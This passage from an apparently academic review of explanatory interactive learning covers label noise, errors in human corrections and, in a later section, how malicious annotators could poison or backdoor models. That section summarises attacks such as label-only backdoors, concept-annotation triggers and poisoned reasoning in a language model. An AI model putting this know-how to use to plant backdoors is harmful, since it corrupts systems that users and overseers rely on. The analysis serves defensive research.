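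Attribute accuracy on CUB could still be 85% when species accuracy had fallen to 4% because many attributes are rare, and a model can score well on a rare attribute by always predicting that it is absent. Suppose that 10% of images show a certain attribute. If 10% of the labels flip, 18% of images are marked as having it (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1), and half of those marks are wrong. If 40% flip, 42% of images are marked, and only one in seven of those shows the attribute. A model that learned nothing from such labels and always answered "absent" would still be right 90% of the time.

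### Where the damage comes from

The damage was concentrated in about 23% of the attributes, which Park and colleagues call susceptible because their accuracy fell by more than the average. With 40% of labels flipped, accuracy was 39.6% on susceptible attributes and 98.6% on the others. Accuracy below 50% on a yes/no question suggests that the model was consistently wrong rather than guessing. It may have predicted "absent" by default for attributes that a species has, although the researchers weighted the loss to counteract this tendency.

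Susceptible attributes lose more than average by definition, but they don't have to matter for predicting the species. In 189 of the 200 species, however, the five attributes with the most influence on the prediction were all susceptible. Correcting fewer than five susceptible attributes at test time was often enough to match a model trained on clean labels. Most of the damage therefore seems to come from a few attributes, though a direct test would corrupt only those attributes in training.

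The final layer also causes part of the loss. In separate training, it learns from people's annotations, but at test time it receives the attribute predictor's outputs, which contain different errors. Training it on those outputs instead raised accuracy on CUB with 30% of labels flipped from 23.3% to 47.0%, although the attribute predictions were equally accurate in both cases.

Training both parts together appears to protect the model even better. With 40% of labels flipped, this version still recognised 50.1% of birds and 81.7% of the AwA2 animals. But its attribute accuracy was only about 57% on both datasets, close to chance. The model had presumably learned to encode whatever helped it identify the species in its attribute outputs, whether or not this matched the attributes' names. HINT's tolerance of inverted cues on visual questions had a similar cause.

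### Consistent errors

Random flips may be unusually harmful to accuracy because they give images of the same species different labels. Park and colleagues also asked ChatGPT to list the attributes of each CUB species. By their measure, its answers agreed with the human annotations 21.8% of the time, yet a model trained on them scored 68.5%, a loss of 5.8 points. The agreement figure probably counts overlap among the attributes marked as present, because if it counted all yes/no answers, ChatGPT would have done much worse than flipping a coin.

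ChatGPT's errors were the same for every image of a species, so the attributes could still help tell species apart. In an extreme case, an annotator might misunderstand the form and swap "present" and "absent" everywhere. The final layer could then make exactly the same predictions as with correct labels by reversing its weights and adjusting its constant term. But every attribute in the explanation would be wrong, and a person who later corrected one would push the prediction in the wrong direction.

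Some structured errors are more harmful. When Park and colleagues confined errors to groups of related attributes, such as wing colours, or flipped neighbouring attributes together, accuracy fell about as much as with independent flips.

### Wrong corrections at test time

A wrong correction at test time affects one prediction and leaves the model itself unchanged. Because the final layer is linear, its effect is easy to calculate. The score of species $k$ is

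$$s_k=b_k+\sum_j w_{kj}c_j$$

where $c_j$ is the value of attribute $j$, $w_{kj}$ its weight for that species and $b_k$ a constant. Wrongly changing attribute $j$ from 0 to 1 adds $w_{kj}$ to the score. The prediction switches from species $k$ to species $l$ only if $w_{lj}-w_{kj}$ is larger than the lead of $k$ over $l$.

Park and colleagues set randomly chosen attributes to the wrong values. Models trained on clean labels lost little accuracy from a few of these errors, while those trained on noisy labels lost much more. Training on noisy labels may shrink the predicted species' lead over the others, so that a smaller change overturns the prediction, but the experiment didn't measure this.

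Correct interventions can't fully undo bad training either. When the researchers replaced every predicted attribute with its true value, a model trained on clean CUB labels identified 99.8% of birds. A model trained with 30% of the labels flipped identified 89.4%, and one trained with 40% flipped identified only 53.1%, which is lower than the clean model's accuracy without interventions.

### Two different 40% figures

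Human rationales lost their advantage when 40% of the marked words were missing, and concept models collapsed on CUB when 40% of the attribute labels were wrong. These figures can't be compared directly, because the words were missing from the input to a trained model, while the wrong labels were in the training data. The failures also differ, since BERT fell back to 68%, its score on full passages, while the bird classifier fell to 4%.

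The percentages measure different things. Removing 40% of a 52-word rationale changes about 21 of the 336 yes/no marks in a passage, or 6%. If an annotator instead got a random 6% of all the marks wrong, the rationale would lose about 3 words and gain about 17 extra ones, which should do much less harm. It is therefore hard to judge the damage from an error rate without also knowing the kind of error.

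### Corrections written as phrases

Clarify, a system from Lee, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Clarify*, lets a person correct an image classifier with a short phrase. The person sees right and wrong predictions for one class and completes a sentence about what the images with errors have in them. A separate image-and-text model then divides the training images of that class into those that match the phrase and those that don't. The classifier trains again to minimise

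$$\max\left(L(D_{\text{match}}),\,L(D_{\text{other}})\right)$$

where each $L$ is the average loss on one of the two groups.

This formula should make some wrong phrases fairly harmless. It treats both groups alike, so naming the wrong group makes no difference if the images are divided the same way. An irrelevant phrase would often produce two groups of similar difficulty, and training would then stay close to normal. A phrase that picks out a few odd or mislabelled images could do more harm, because training would concentrate on them. Lee and colleagues' results test these predictions from the formula only indirectly.

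In their study, 26 people without special training wrote phrases for two datasets. The phrases for Waterbirds included useful ones such as "forest" and less promising ones such as "eyes", "humans" and "a bird with no head". The headline result uses only each person's best phrase, meaning the one that gave the highest accuracy on the worst group of images. That accuracy averaged 69.8%, compared with 63.4% for the uncorrected model, while accuracy over all images fell from 96.0% to 84.1%. The standard deviation between people was 9.0 points, so if the scores were roughly normally distributed, about a quarter of the participants did worse than the uncorrected model even with their best phrase.

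The closest thing to a test of poor descriptions used keywords that another program, Bias-to-Text, had generated for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Some just restated the class, such as "goat" for bighorn sheep. After training with these keywords, accuracy on the harder group of images fell from 45.2% to 44.3%. With phrases that the researchers wrote, it rose from 21.1% to 28.7%. The groups identified with the researchers' phrases were harder, which left more room for improvement, so the two changes aren't strictly comparable. Still, the weak keywords seem to have done little damage, even though they didn't help.

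## What mistakes do real people make when they correct explanations?

Programs generated nearly all the bad corrections in the experiments described so far. User studies can show whether people make similar mistakes, but many measure people's opinions of a model rather than how well they correct it.

### Does it matter when the model's errors appear?

An annotator in XIL sees explanations one after another, so a run of good or bad ones early on might affect how they treat the rest, which psychologists call an order effect.

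*Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2021) describes a study in which 110 students used a video search tool to check whether kitchen staff were following a set of rules, such as one limiting pineapple to three days a week. The tool recognised some of the things in these rules well and others badly. Students who started with the tool's strengths made more mistakes, apparently because they came to trust it too much. Those who started with its weaknesses made fewer mistakes but underestimated what it did well. The students had no way to correct the model, so their mistakes were in checking the rules.

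Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, studied a task closer to XIL. They showed 153 crowd workers 90 images with boxes around what a system had supposedly recognised as faces. Some workers deleted wrong boxes and drew missing ones, while others only judged whether the system was right. Those who corrected boxes trusted the system less and thought it less accurate, whether its real accuracy rose, fell or stayed the same. The researchers did not measure how good the corrections were, and they excluded anyone who misjudged more than a quarter of the system's right or wrong outputs.

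The loss of trust may not be robust. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) reused part of the earlier data and added new groups. This time, correcting boxes had no significant effect on trust, although the abstract still says that feedback lowered it. People who corrected boxes were more inclined to think the system had got worse.

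*Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025, in the AAAI 2026 proceedings) reports two studies that measured people's corrections, with 713 participants in total. Each person saw heavily blurred photographs containing one face, with a box that supposedly showed which part of the image a classifier had used. The person had six seconds to confirm the box or move it, but could not resize it. There was no real classifier, and the researchers had placed the boxes themselves. In the first study, they placed 60% of the boxes exactly right, and the rest overlapped the true position by a quarter or not at all.

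They scored each correction by its overlap with the true box:

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{\text{area}(\text{true box}\cap\text{participant's box})}{\text{area}(\text{true box})}$$

In the first study, 359 people each judged 40 images. Between the first and second halves, the share of correct boxes rose from 40% to 80%, stayed at 60%, or fell from 80% to 40%. Average accuracy was 0.76, 0.75 and 0.76, respectively. In the second study, 354 people completed two sessions and believed the model had learned from feedback in between. The first session had 40%, 60% or 80% correct boxes. The second session was the same for everyone, and accuracy in it was 0.78 in all three groups.

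Order had some statistically significant effects, but they were small and inconsistent. When the model's boxes were wrong, people in the first study scored 0.70 if the model got worse over time and 0.67 if it stayed the same. In the second study, the three groups scored between 0.68 and 0.70 on wrong boxes. Pesenti and colleagues acknowledge that these differences could be noise and conclude that order effects are not a serious obstacle to XIL.

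Nourani and colleagues may have found a larger effect because their students could save a lot of work by trusting the tool instead of watching videos, whereas checking a box takes one look at a photograph. If so, order effects might return in XIL tasks where explanations are laborious to check, such as those involving long documents or medical scans.

### Corrections that make things worse

Pesenti and colleagues describe the corrections as generally satisfactory. The table compares people's boxes with the ones they were given. For this reference, we calculated the averages for the given boxes from the numbers of right, partly wrong and wrong boxes.

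| Images | Overlap of given boxes | Overlap after corrections |
|---|---|---|
| First study, easy | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| First study, difficult | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Second study, second session, easy | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| Second study, second session, difficult | 0.68 | 0.66 |

People greatly improved the boxes on easy images, but on difficult images their boxes were on average no better than the ones they started with.

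This happened because people also moved boxes that were already right. In the first study, the overlap of these boxes fell from 1 to 0.92 on easy images and to 0.67 on difficult ones. The averages don't show whether many people moved the boxes slightly or a few moved them a long way. The instructions to move any box that could be even slightly better placed may have encouraged needless changes.

Across all images in the first study, people's corrections lowered the overlap by an average of 0.20 for each correct box and raised it by about 0.57 for each wrong one. At those rates, corrections would do more harm than good if fewer than about 26% of the boxes were wrong. As the model's explanations improve, the same annotators could therefore start to make them worse. However, people might move fewer boxes if they saw fewer errors, and the task would be much easier with a clear image and no time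 limit.

### Boundaries, haste and plausible mistakes

When people can move a box but not resize it, every misplaced box misses part of the true box and covers an equal area outside it. At an overlap of 0.76, 24% of the true box is unmarked. Even a perfectly placed box includes some background, because faces aren't rectangular. An oval that touches all four sides of a box fills about 79% of it.

Freehand drawing avoids the corners but allows other mistakes. *Designing a Direct Feedback Loop between Humans and Convolutional Neural Networks* (Sun, Gao and colleagues, 2023) uses a training method that accounts for three flaws in people's drawings: inexact boundaries, missing regions, and all-or-nothing marks where the model's own map has many shades. These flaws are assumptions built into the method, not mistakes counted in people's drawings.

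The best evidence on haste comes from a study of labelling. *Human Factors in Interactive Online Machine Learning* (Tegen, Davidsson and Persson, 2023) gave 18 volunteers four seconds to label one, three, six or nine pictures of cats and dogs at once. With one or three pictures, models trained on the volunteers' labels did about as well as models trained on perfect labels, but the gap widened as the number of pictures grew. Once the model could make predictions, the program preselected the model's predicted label and treated an unchanged label as the person's answer, so a volunteer who ran out of time appeared to agree with the model. An XIL program that treats every unchanged explanation as approved would have the same problem.

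Fatigue is harder to judge from these studies because the tasks were short. In Pesenti and colleagues' second study, the second session used nearly the same images and boxes as their first study. People who had already judged 40 other images scored 0.78, compared with 0.76 for those who were just starting, so there was no sign of fatigue. But 80 images at six seconds each take at most eight minutes, and someone who marks images all day may well do worse.

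People may also accept an explanation that is wrong but plausible. In Pesenti and colleagues' first study, half of the wrong boxes covered a quarter of the true region, so even perfect corrections would have overlapped the wrong boxes by 0.125 on average. The actual overlap was 0.14 on easy images and 0.22 on difficult ones. In the second study, perfect corrections would have overlapped by 0.19, but the actual overlap was 0.28 on easy images and 0.34 on difficult ones. People therefore seem to have stayed too close to the model's mistakes, especially when they could hardly see the face, although some of the extra overlap could also come from ordinary imprecision.

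Highlighted words leave more room for this kind of error, because there is no single correct list of the most important words in a text. In 2026, Honeycutt and colleagues showed 144 crowd workers and 94 students a classifier that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science and displayed the five words that influenced it most. They had altered the classifier so that "hardware", "instruction" and "architecture" counted as evidence for history. Both groups thought the classifier became more accurate over three rounds, though it never changed. The students also rated its highlighted words as more relevant in the last round than in the first. People may get used to a model's reasons. However, the researchers analysed these ratings and not the corrected word lists, so the results don't show how often people caught the three planted errors.

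Annotators may not notice that they have misunderstood an explanation. Students in Nourani and colleagues' study were more confident about predicting the video tool's output when they had seen its explanations, but they were right about 60% of the time with or without them. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) similarly found that people without technical training felt they understood explanations less well after researchers tested their understanding.

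### Why more annotators don't always help

A common remedy for unreliable annotators is to ask several people and combine their answers. This works well if their errors are independent, meaning that knowing one person's error doesn't help predict another's, but it doesn't remove an error that they all share.

Suppose that annotator $i$ places a box too far to the right by $b+u_i$ pixels. The shift $b$ is the same for everyone, while $u_i$ varies independently between people, with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$. If $n$ people mark the image and a program averages their positions, the expected squared error is

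$$b^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

More annotators make the second term smaller but leave the first unchanged.

The same is true of a majority vote on whether a pixel is relevant. The table, calculated for this reference, assumes that each annotator mislabels 20% of pixels. In the last row, all annotators mislabel the same 10% of pixels, and their remaining errors are independent.

| Errors | One annotator | Majority of 5 | Majority of 11 |
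|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 20% | 5.8% | 1.2% |
| All shared | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Half shared | 20% | 11.0% | 10.0% |

Voting can make a common mistake more common. If five people each independently have a 60% chance of wrongly marking a pixel, a majority will mark it 68% of the time.

Annotators in XIL are likely to make some of the same errors because they see the same explanation, use the same tool and follow the same instructions. If the explanation doesn't show a shortcut, as happened with a GradCAM map in Decoy MNIST, they may all submit empty masks. A drawing tool that suggests a boundary can lead everyone to accept the same flawed outline. High agreement would then look like a sign of quality even though the corrections are wrong.

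Pesenti and colleagues' results suggest that people tend to make mistakes on the same images. In their first study, accuracy differed by 0.26 between easy and difficult images, while the standard deviation between participants was only 0.08 to 0.10. The researchers chose the images to differ in difficulty, which exaggerates the contrast. People can also get the same image wrong in different directions, and averaging across people would remove some of that error.

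One person's misunderstanding can also affect everything that person marks. If someone swaps the meanings of 1 and 0 in a mask, four other annotators marking the same images can outvote them. If each image has only one annotator, which is cheaper, all of that person's masks will stay inverted.

Shared errors can do less damage than independent ones. ChatGPT's consistent mistakes about bird species reduced accuracy much less than heavy random noise did. With a penalty method, however, I expect a shared error to do more damage if it repeatedly marks the same true evidence as irrelevant, because scattered errors would penalise a different part of the evidence in each image and leave the rest usable.

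### How realistic are the simulated errors?

The shifted masks that Ghitu and colleagues tested are the closest match to the boxes people placed in Pesenti and colleagues' studies. Their enlarged masks resemble a loose outline, so it matters that these masks did the most harm in their experiment. Friedrich and colleagues' half-marked squares are less realistic, partly because the marked area never includes anything outside the square.

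Their arbitrary rectangles are probably the least realistic, because people looking at an image will usually aim for something in it, even if they choose the wrong thing. Empty masks are plausible when people run out of time. Pesenti and colleagues discarded 7% to 8% of the responses in their first study because people gave no answer or were still moving the box at the last moment. A real project would have to decide what to do with such responses.

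The biggest difference is that people react to the explanation the model shows, whereas a program usually corrupts a mask without regard to it. In the first study, people's accuracy was 0.80 when the given box was right and 0.69 when it was wrong, so their corrections were less accurate where correction was most needed. A simulation could reproduce this by moving each mask part of the way towards the model's own map, and further on difficult images.

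Some studies have trained models on real people's corrections, mistakes included. Sun and colleagues asked 12 people who build image classifiers to correct one that distinguished men from women. The classifier relied on a green star that the researchers had added to some of the training pictures of men. A program suggested a better region for the classifier to use, which each person could accept or redraw. The researchers trained a separate model on each person's corrections. All 12 models were more accurate than one trained further without corrections, and their explanations also improved.

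This suggests that ordinary human errors need not cancel the benefit of XIL, at least when experienced developers correct an obvious shortcut with help from a program. But the researchers did not train a matching model on perfect masks, so it is unknown how much the participants' errors harmed the model. The Clarify study also trained classifiers on phrases its participants wrote, but it compared them only with classifiers trained without phrases, not with ones trained on corrected phrases. Tegen and colleagues made the equivalent comparison for labels. No study appears to have done so for explanations by training the same model once on participants' masks and once on error-free masks for the same images.

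## Can a malicious annotator do more through explanations than through false labels?

The participants in those studies were trying to help. A malicious annotator would choose the errors that do the most damage, such as marking true evidence as irrelevant on every image. No published experiment appears to have given an XIL method corrections chosen to do harm, so any answer has to rest on the methods' formulas and on experiments with related attacks. These suggest that false corrections could make a model much worse without any false labels, but that they are a poor way to force one particular wrong answer, which false labels can do very reliably.

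### What the attacker sees and controls

*Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017) describes an attacker by goal, knowledge and capability, as security researchers usually do. One of its examples, PDFRate, resembles XIL. PDFRate is an online service that checks PDF files for malware. It let users confirm or reject its verdicts, and a malicious user could have gradually made it worse by sending wrong feedback.

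An XIL annotator sees the model's predictions and explanations, and sees new ones after each round of training, so an attacker can check whether the attack is working. The attacker would not normally see the test set, the value of λ or other people's corrections. The program chooses the images, but the attacker can decide which ones to answer honestly.

The attacker may be able to change the label, the mask or both on each image. If 20 people share the work equally, one attacker controls 5% of it. A group of attackers, or one person with several accounts, controls more.

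The attacker may want the model to fail in general, to fail on one group (such as X-rays from a particular hospital), or to keep using a chosen shortcut. If the shortcut is a pattern that the attacker can add to any image, it is called a trigger, and the attack is called a backdoor. A backdoored model works normally unless an image contains the trigger, in which case it predicts the label that the attacker chose.

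### What false labels can do on their own

Most backdoor attacks add a trigger to some training images and change their labels. In *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023) showed that changing the labels alone is enough. Their attack, FLIP, first trains a model with an ordinary backdoor, then searches for false labels that make training on unaltered images change the model in a similar way. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, they changed 1,000 labels, or 2% of the total. The resulting model gave the attacker's chosen label for 99.4% of test images with the trigger, while its accuracy on ordinary images fell by only 1.8%.

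An annotator who received a random 2% of the images might not do as well as FLIP, which picks the most useful labels to change from the whole training set. Jha and colleagues have in mind a group of annotators working together, and report that the attack still works when the attacker doesn't fully know the training data or the model.

False labels can also be hard to find. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) points out that there is no reason for FLIP's label changes to fall within one class, so a defence that looks for suspicious labels within a single class may miss them. An attacker therefore doesn't need masks to avoid detection, although masks may help.

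### The case for treating corrections as a separate threat

A malicious annotator can attach a false correction to a true label, so checking every label against its image won't reveal the attack, even if every mask covers the true evidence. Testing the trained model may not reveal it either, because the ordinary test data can still contain the shortcut.

A correction also contains more information than a label, and it acts on the model's reasons instead of its answer. *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (2018), an early paper on CAIPI, recommends corrections for "more directly affecting the learner's beliefs". This direct influence is as useful to an attacker as to an honest annotator.

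The explanation weight λ can amplify the attack. With the usual loss for classification, the derivative of one example's loss with respect to the model's score for class $k$, before the scores become probabilities, is

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{pred}}}{\partial s_k}=\hat y_k-y_k$$

where $\hat y_k$ is the predicted probability of class $k$, and $y_k$ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. This always lies between −1 and 1, so there is a limit to how hard one false label can push on the scores. A gradient penalty has the form $\lambda g^2$, and its derivative with respect to the gradient $g$ is $2\lambda g$. A false mask can therefore push much harder if λ is 1,000, as it was in most of Ross and colleagues' experiments, though the push fades as the model stops using the marked pixels.

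With a penalty method, honest masks don't directly cancel out the attack, even though λ multiplies them too. If an attacker marks the digit as irrelevant and an honest annotator marks only the square, the honest mask has zeros on the digit, which add nothing to the loss. No honest mask can offset a penalty on a feature, so only the prediction loss counteracts the attack. A false label, by comparison, competes with all the honest labels on similar images. The squared-error version of HINT is also less vulnerable to this attack, because honest masks pull the explanation back towards the digit.

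The linear model used earlier, with one true feature and one shortcut, allows a rough comparison of false masks with false labels. The table shows the model's error on shifted data, calculated for this reference. A false label reverses the sign of y, and only the third column includes incorrect masks.

| λ | No attack | 10% of masks on the true evidence | 10% of labels reversed, chosen at random | 10% of labels reversed, largest values of y |
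|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 0.82 |

Reversing a random 10% of the labels reduces both weights to 80% of their usual size, because the reversed examples cancel the effect of another 10%. Reversing the 10% with the largest absolute values reduces the weights to 12%, because those examples account for about 44% of the variance of y if y is normally distributed. The false masks do about as much harm as reversing random labels when λ is 1, and about as much as reversing the largest labels when λ is 100. An attacker who can falsify both masks and labels does more harm than one who can falsify only one of them. At λ = 10, false masks and random false labels together give an error of 0.47.

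Class labels have no size, so an attacker can't exploit them in quite this way. An attacker still gains by choosing false labels carefully, as FLIP demonstrates. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes earlier work in which carefully chosen false labels damaged even classifiers trained to withstand bad data.

Making the linear model fail in general is also much easier than controlling what it relies on. When 10% of the masks cover the true evidence and λ = 10, the weight on the shortcut is only 0.06, because the honest annotators' masks keep penalising it. To make the model rely more on the shortcut than on the evidence, the attacker would have to control about 49% of the masks.

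### What a mask cannot teach

A penalty doesn't indicate which class the model should predict. An attacker can bring back the grey square by marking the digits, but only because the square already predicts the labels. If a trigger never appears in training, penalising other features gives the model no reason to associate the trigger with the attacker's chosen class. FLIP can use false labels to create that association without putting the trigger in any training image. For backdoors, false labels are therefore more powerful than false penalties.

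A reward can do somewhat more, since it can increase the model's sensitivity to a region that doesn't yet predict anything. If the explanation map is for the labelled class, rewarding one corner on every image of a 3 should make that corner count towards a 3. But the mask doesn't specify what pattern in the corner should raise the score, and the training images don't show one either if the corner is black in all of them. This limit follows from the formula, and nobody appears to have tested it on a network.

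With counterexamples, the attacker adds training data, so results from ordinary data poisoning apply. Each correction can produce several copies of an image, which can greatly increase one person's influence. Suppose an attacker corrects 10 of 1,000 images and rejects four highlighted components in each, and the program makes five copies per component. The attacker has added 200 images, or one sixth of the enlarged training set, if nobody else's corrections add any.

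Those copies can do harm even though their labels are true. In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) used about 50 correctly labelled images to make a fully trained network misclassify one chosen test image. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) reports success rates above 50% when 1% of the training set is poisoned, even if the attacker has no access to the victim's model. *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (2021) argues that some attacks on training images work by adding tiny patterns that the model learns as shortcuts.

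All these attackers chose the pixel values carefully. In CAIPI, the annotator chooses which component to alter, but the program picks its new values, often at random. This removes most of an attacker's control, although they can still erase the true evidence. A system that let annotators draw or upload their own counterexamples would restore that control.

### Backdoors through concept annotations

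The closest published attack is on concept bottleneck models, which predict a label from named attributes. In *Multimodal Deception in Explainable AI*, Lai, Yang and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors in these models by changing attribute annotations. They picked a set of attributes as the trigger. In a small share of the training examples, they gave those attributes fixed values and changed the label to the class they wanted the model to predict, but left the images unchanged.

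They picked the attributes in two ways. CAT uses attributes that have little to do with the target class, so that the changes are less conspicuous. CAT+ picks attributes one at a time for their statistical association with the target class. The trigger contained 20 of 116 attributes for CUB, a dataset of birds, and 17 of 85 for AwA, a dataset of animals. In the table, success is the percentage of test images from other classes that the model assigned to the target class when the trigger was present.

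| Dataset and share of examples altered | Ordinary accuracy, CAT | Ordinary accuracy, CAT+ | Success, CAT | Success, CAT+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, none | 80.7 | 80.7 | | |
| CUB, 2% | 80.4 | 80.3 | 24.4 | 77.7 |
| CUB, 5% | 78.2 | 78.8 | 35.9 | 87.5 |
| CUB, 10% | 75.0 | 75.5 | 59.3 | 93.0 |
| AwA, none | 84.7 | 84.7 | | |
| AwA, 2% | 83.0 | 82.9 | 31.4 | 25.3 |
| AwA, 5% | 80.9 | 80.6 | 50.0 | 45.4 |
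| AwA, 10% | 76.1 | 77.0 | 64.8 | 65.3 |

The strongest result is the 77.7% success rate on CUB with 2% of examples altered, because ordinary accuracy fell by less than half a point. When Lai and colleagues targeted other bird species, the attack worked easily on some and barely worked on others.

These numbers don't show what false corrections can do when the labels are true, because the attack changed both the corrections and the labels. There is also no run with false labels alone for comparison. Lai and colleagues define a version that keeps every label true by altering only examples that already belong to the target class, but they focus on the version with false labels. On CUB, the version with true labels could alter very few images, because each of the 200 species accounts for only about 0.5% of them, a quarter of the smallest share in the table.

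The false labels would also be easy to notice by counting the images for each species. CUB has only about 6,000 training images, so altering 2% of them adds about 120 to the target species. That species would then have about 150 images, while every other species would have 30 or fewer.

Another difficulty is getting the trigger into the model at test time. The researchers wrote it directly into the attributes the model had predicted, which they acknowledge a real attacker could not do. A real attacker would need to alter a photograph so that the model detected all 20 attributes in it, and the researchers mostly leave this as an open problem.

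Overwriting the attributes may by itself also account for part of the success. The trigger changes about a sixth of a bird's attributes, and CAT+ favours attributes associated with the target species, so even a model trained on clean data might sometimes switch to that species. The main results don't include a test of the trigger on such a model. This matters less for CAT, which uses attributes that are nearly irrelevant to the target.

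Three computer-vision experts tried to tell 30 altered samples from 30 clean ones by their attributes. Their F1 scores, which combine the share of altered samples they found with the share of the samples they flagged that were in fact altered, were 0.67, 0.34 and 0.06. GPT-4 with vision scored between 0.61 and 0.65. Someone who called every sample altered would have scored 0.67, so neither the experts nor the model showed any real ability to spot the attack. This supports the claim that false attributes are hard to recognise one example at a time. Real annotations are often incomplete or subjective too, which makes an attacker's false ones somewhat harder to notice.

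*Birds look like cars* (2025) indirectly supports the worry about malicious annotators. It demonstrates attacks on models that explain a prediction by comparing parts of an image with stored examples, and argues that these attacks don't carry over to concept bottleneck models because people's attribute labels constrain how those models are trained. It suggests that an attacker would need other methods, such as interfering with how the concepts are generated and labelled.

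### False reasoning with true answers

*Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated* (Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to separating the effects of false reasons from those of false labels. The researchers fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter language model on questions, worked reasoning and answers. In the poisoned examples, they left the question and answer unchanged but made the reasoning switch partway through to solving a different problem. They wanted the model to make the same switch when it was later given the original problem, and to give the other problem's answer.

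The attack changed the reasoning far more often than the answers. With 70 poisoned examples per pair of problems, 63.75% of the model's reasoning on test questions switched to another problem, but only 14% of its answers did. It still answered 68% of the questions correctly, compared with 73% when there were 10 examples per pair and the attack had no effect. According to Foerster and colleagues, the answers changed less because the model often detected the inconsistency and corrected itself, and because it tended to return to its normal logic when it moved from the reasoning to the answer.

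Fine-tuning on written reasoning trains the model to produce similar text, whereas a penalty based on a mask directly limits the model's use of certain features. A false mask might therefore affect answers more than false reasoning does. Even so, the experiment is a reason not to judge such an attack by how much it changes the explanations.

A later paper, *Thought-Transfer* (2026), also keeps the answers unchanged, but adds material on an unrelated topic to the reasoning in its poisoned examples to change what the model recommends when someone asks about that topic. Testing the model only on the kinds of question in the poisoned examples could miss such an attack.

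### Attacks on the explanation itself

Many papers about attacks on explanations address a different problem. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) surveys attacks in which the attacker usually wants to mislead the person who reads the explanation. For example, a small change to an image can completely change the map that explains the prediction without changing the prediction itself.

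*Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) describes backdoors that control the map when a marker appears in the image. One version displays a map of the attacker's choice. Another displays the map an unaltered model would produce, which can hide a changed prediction. In *The Effect of Data Poisoning on Counterfactual Explanations*, Artelt, Sharma and colleagues (2024) studied explanations that tell people how to get a better result, such as what a rejected loan applicant would have to change. They added training examples that moved the model's decision boundary, so that applicants would have to change more. Both attacks aim to alter explanations, whereas a malicious XIL annotator uses explanations to alter the model.

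An attacker could combine the two kinds of attack, though this is an inference, not a published result. An attacker who could make the map highlight the true evidence and hide the shortcut might lead honest annotators to mark that evidence as irrelevant. Because the annotators would be following their instructions, checking their records for bad intentions would find nothing.

Other attacks happen only after training. *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* (2026) finds that standard concept bottleneck models are highly vulnerable to changes in their concept layer, but those changes don't come from poisoned annotations. *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* (2022) tested text models by adding misleading text to their inputs. Models trained on human rationales lost 4 to 10 points more accuracy than similar models trained without them. Even honest corrections can therefore make a model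 easier to attack, so any test of malicious corrections needs honest ones as a baseline.

### An experiment that would decide the matter

A fair test would compare false labels with false masks that take the attacker the same effort. Twenty simulated annotators could share the images of Decoy MNIST equally, with none, one, two or four of them malicious. In each run, the attackers would give either false labels with correct masks, true labels with false masks, or false labels with false masks. Researchers could repeat the experiment on a photographic dataset such as Waterbirds, testing a penalty method, a reward method and a counterexample method on both datasets.

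A mask usually takes longer to draw than a label takes to choose, so the researchers should compare attacks that take equal annotator time as well as attacks on equal numbers of images. False masks should be about as large as honest ones, and the counterexample method should make the same number of copies for everyone. The attackers also need equal knowledge and equal computing time to plan. Otherwise, a highly optimised label attack might beat a crude mask attack only because researchers have worked on label attacks for longer.

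The researchers should choose λ on honest data before any attack, then repeat the runs with larger and smaller values. If false masks do more damage than false labels only at a very high λ, the danger comes mainly from giving corrections too much weight.

Each attack should face the same checks on labels, masks and the trained model's behaviour. A stricter check will catch more attackers but also discard more honest work, so every check should be set to discard the same share of honest annotations. A mask over the whole digit may badly damage the model, but anyone who looks at it will see that it is wrong. Comparison runs without defences would show how much of an attack's advantage comes from being hard to detect.

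The researchers should report accuracy on ordinary and shifted test sets, accuracy on the targeted group, and how often a trigger produces the chosen label. They should also test the same trigger on an unpoisoned model. Runs with arbitrary masks would show how much the attacker gains by choosing masks carefully. This matters for a method like RBR, which may collapse without a skilled attack. Because a run either collapses completely or not at all, the researchers should run each condition many times and report every run, not only the average.

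False corrections would count as a separate threat if false masks did more harm than false labels for at least one of the attacker's goals, with the same effort and all the checks in place. If false masks did more harm only when combined with false labels, they would mainly strengthen label attacks. The formulas suggest that false masks are most likely to work for causing general failure in a model trained with a penalty method and a large λ, and least likely to work for planting a trigger that never appears in the training images.

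## How many wrong corrections can a learner tolerate in theory?

Learning theorists have proved limits on the harm that a given number of wrong corrections can do. A proof can cover all attacks, while an experiment can test only those that somebody thought of. But the learner in these proofs is much simpler than a neural network. It keeps a list of rules and changes them one condition at a time.

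### Correcting a comparison

The setting is called discriminative feature feedback. In *Learning from discriminative feature feedback* (Dasgupta, Dey and colleagues, 2018), the learner explains each prediction by pointing to an earlier example with the same label. In the paper's illustration, the learner labels a seahorse a mammal because it resembles a horse. The teacher replies that a seahorse is a fish and names a feature that separates it from a horse, namely that it lives in water. The teacher doesn't reply when the predicted label is right.

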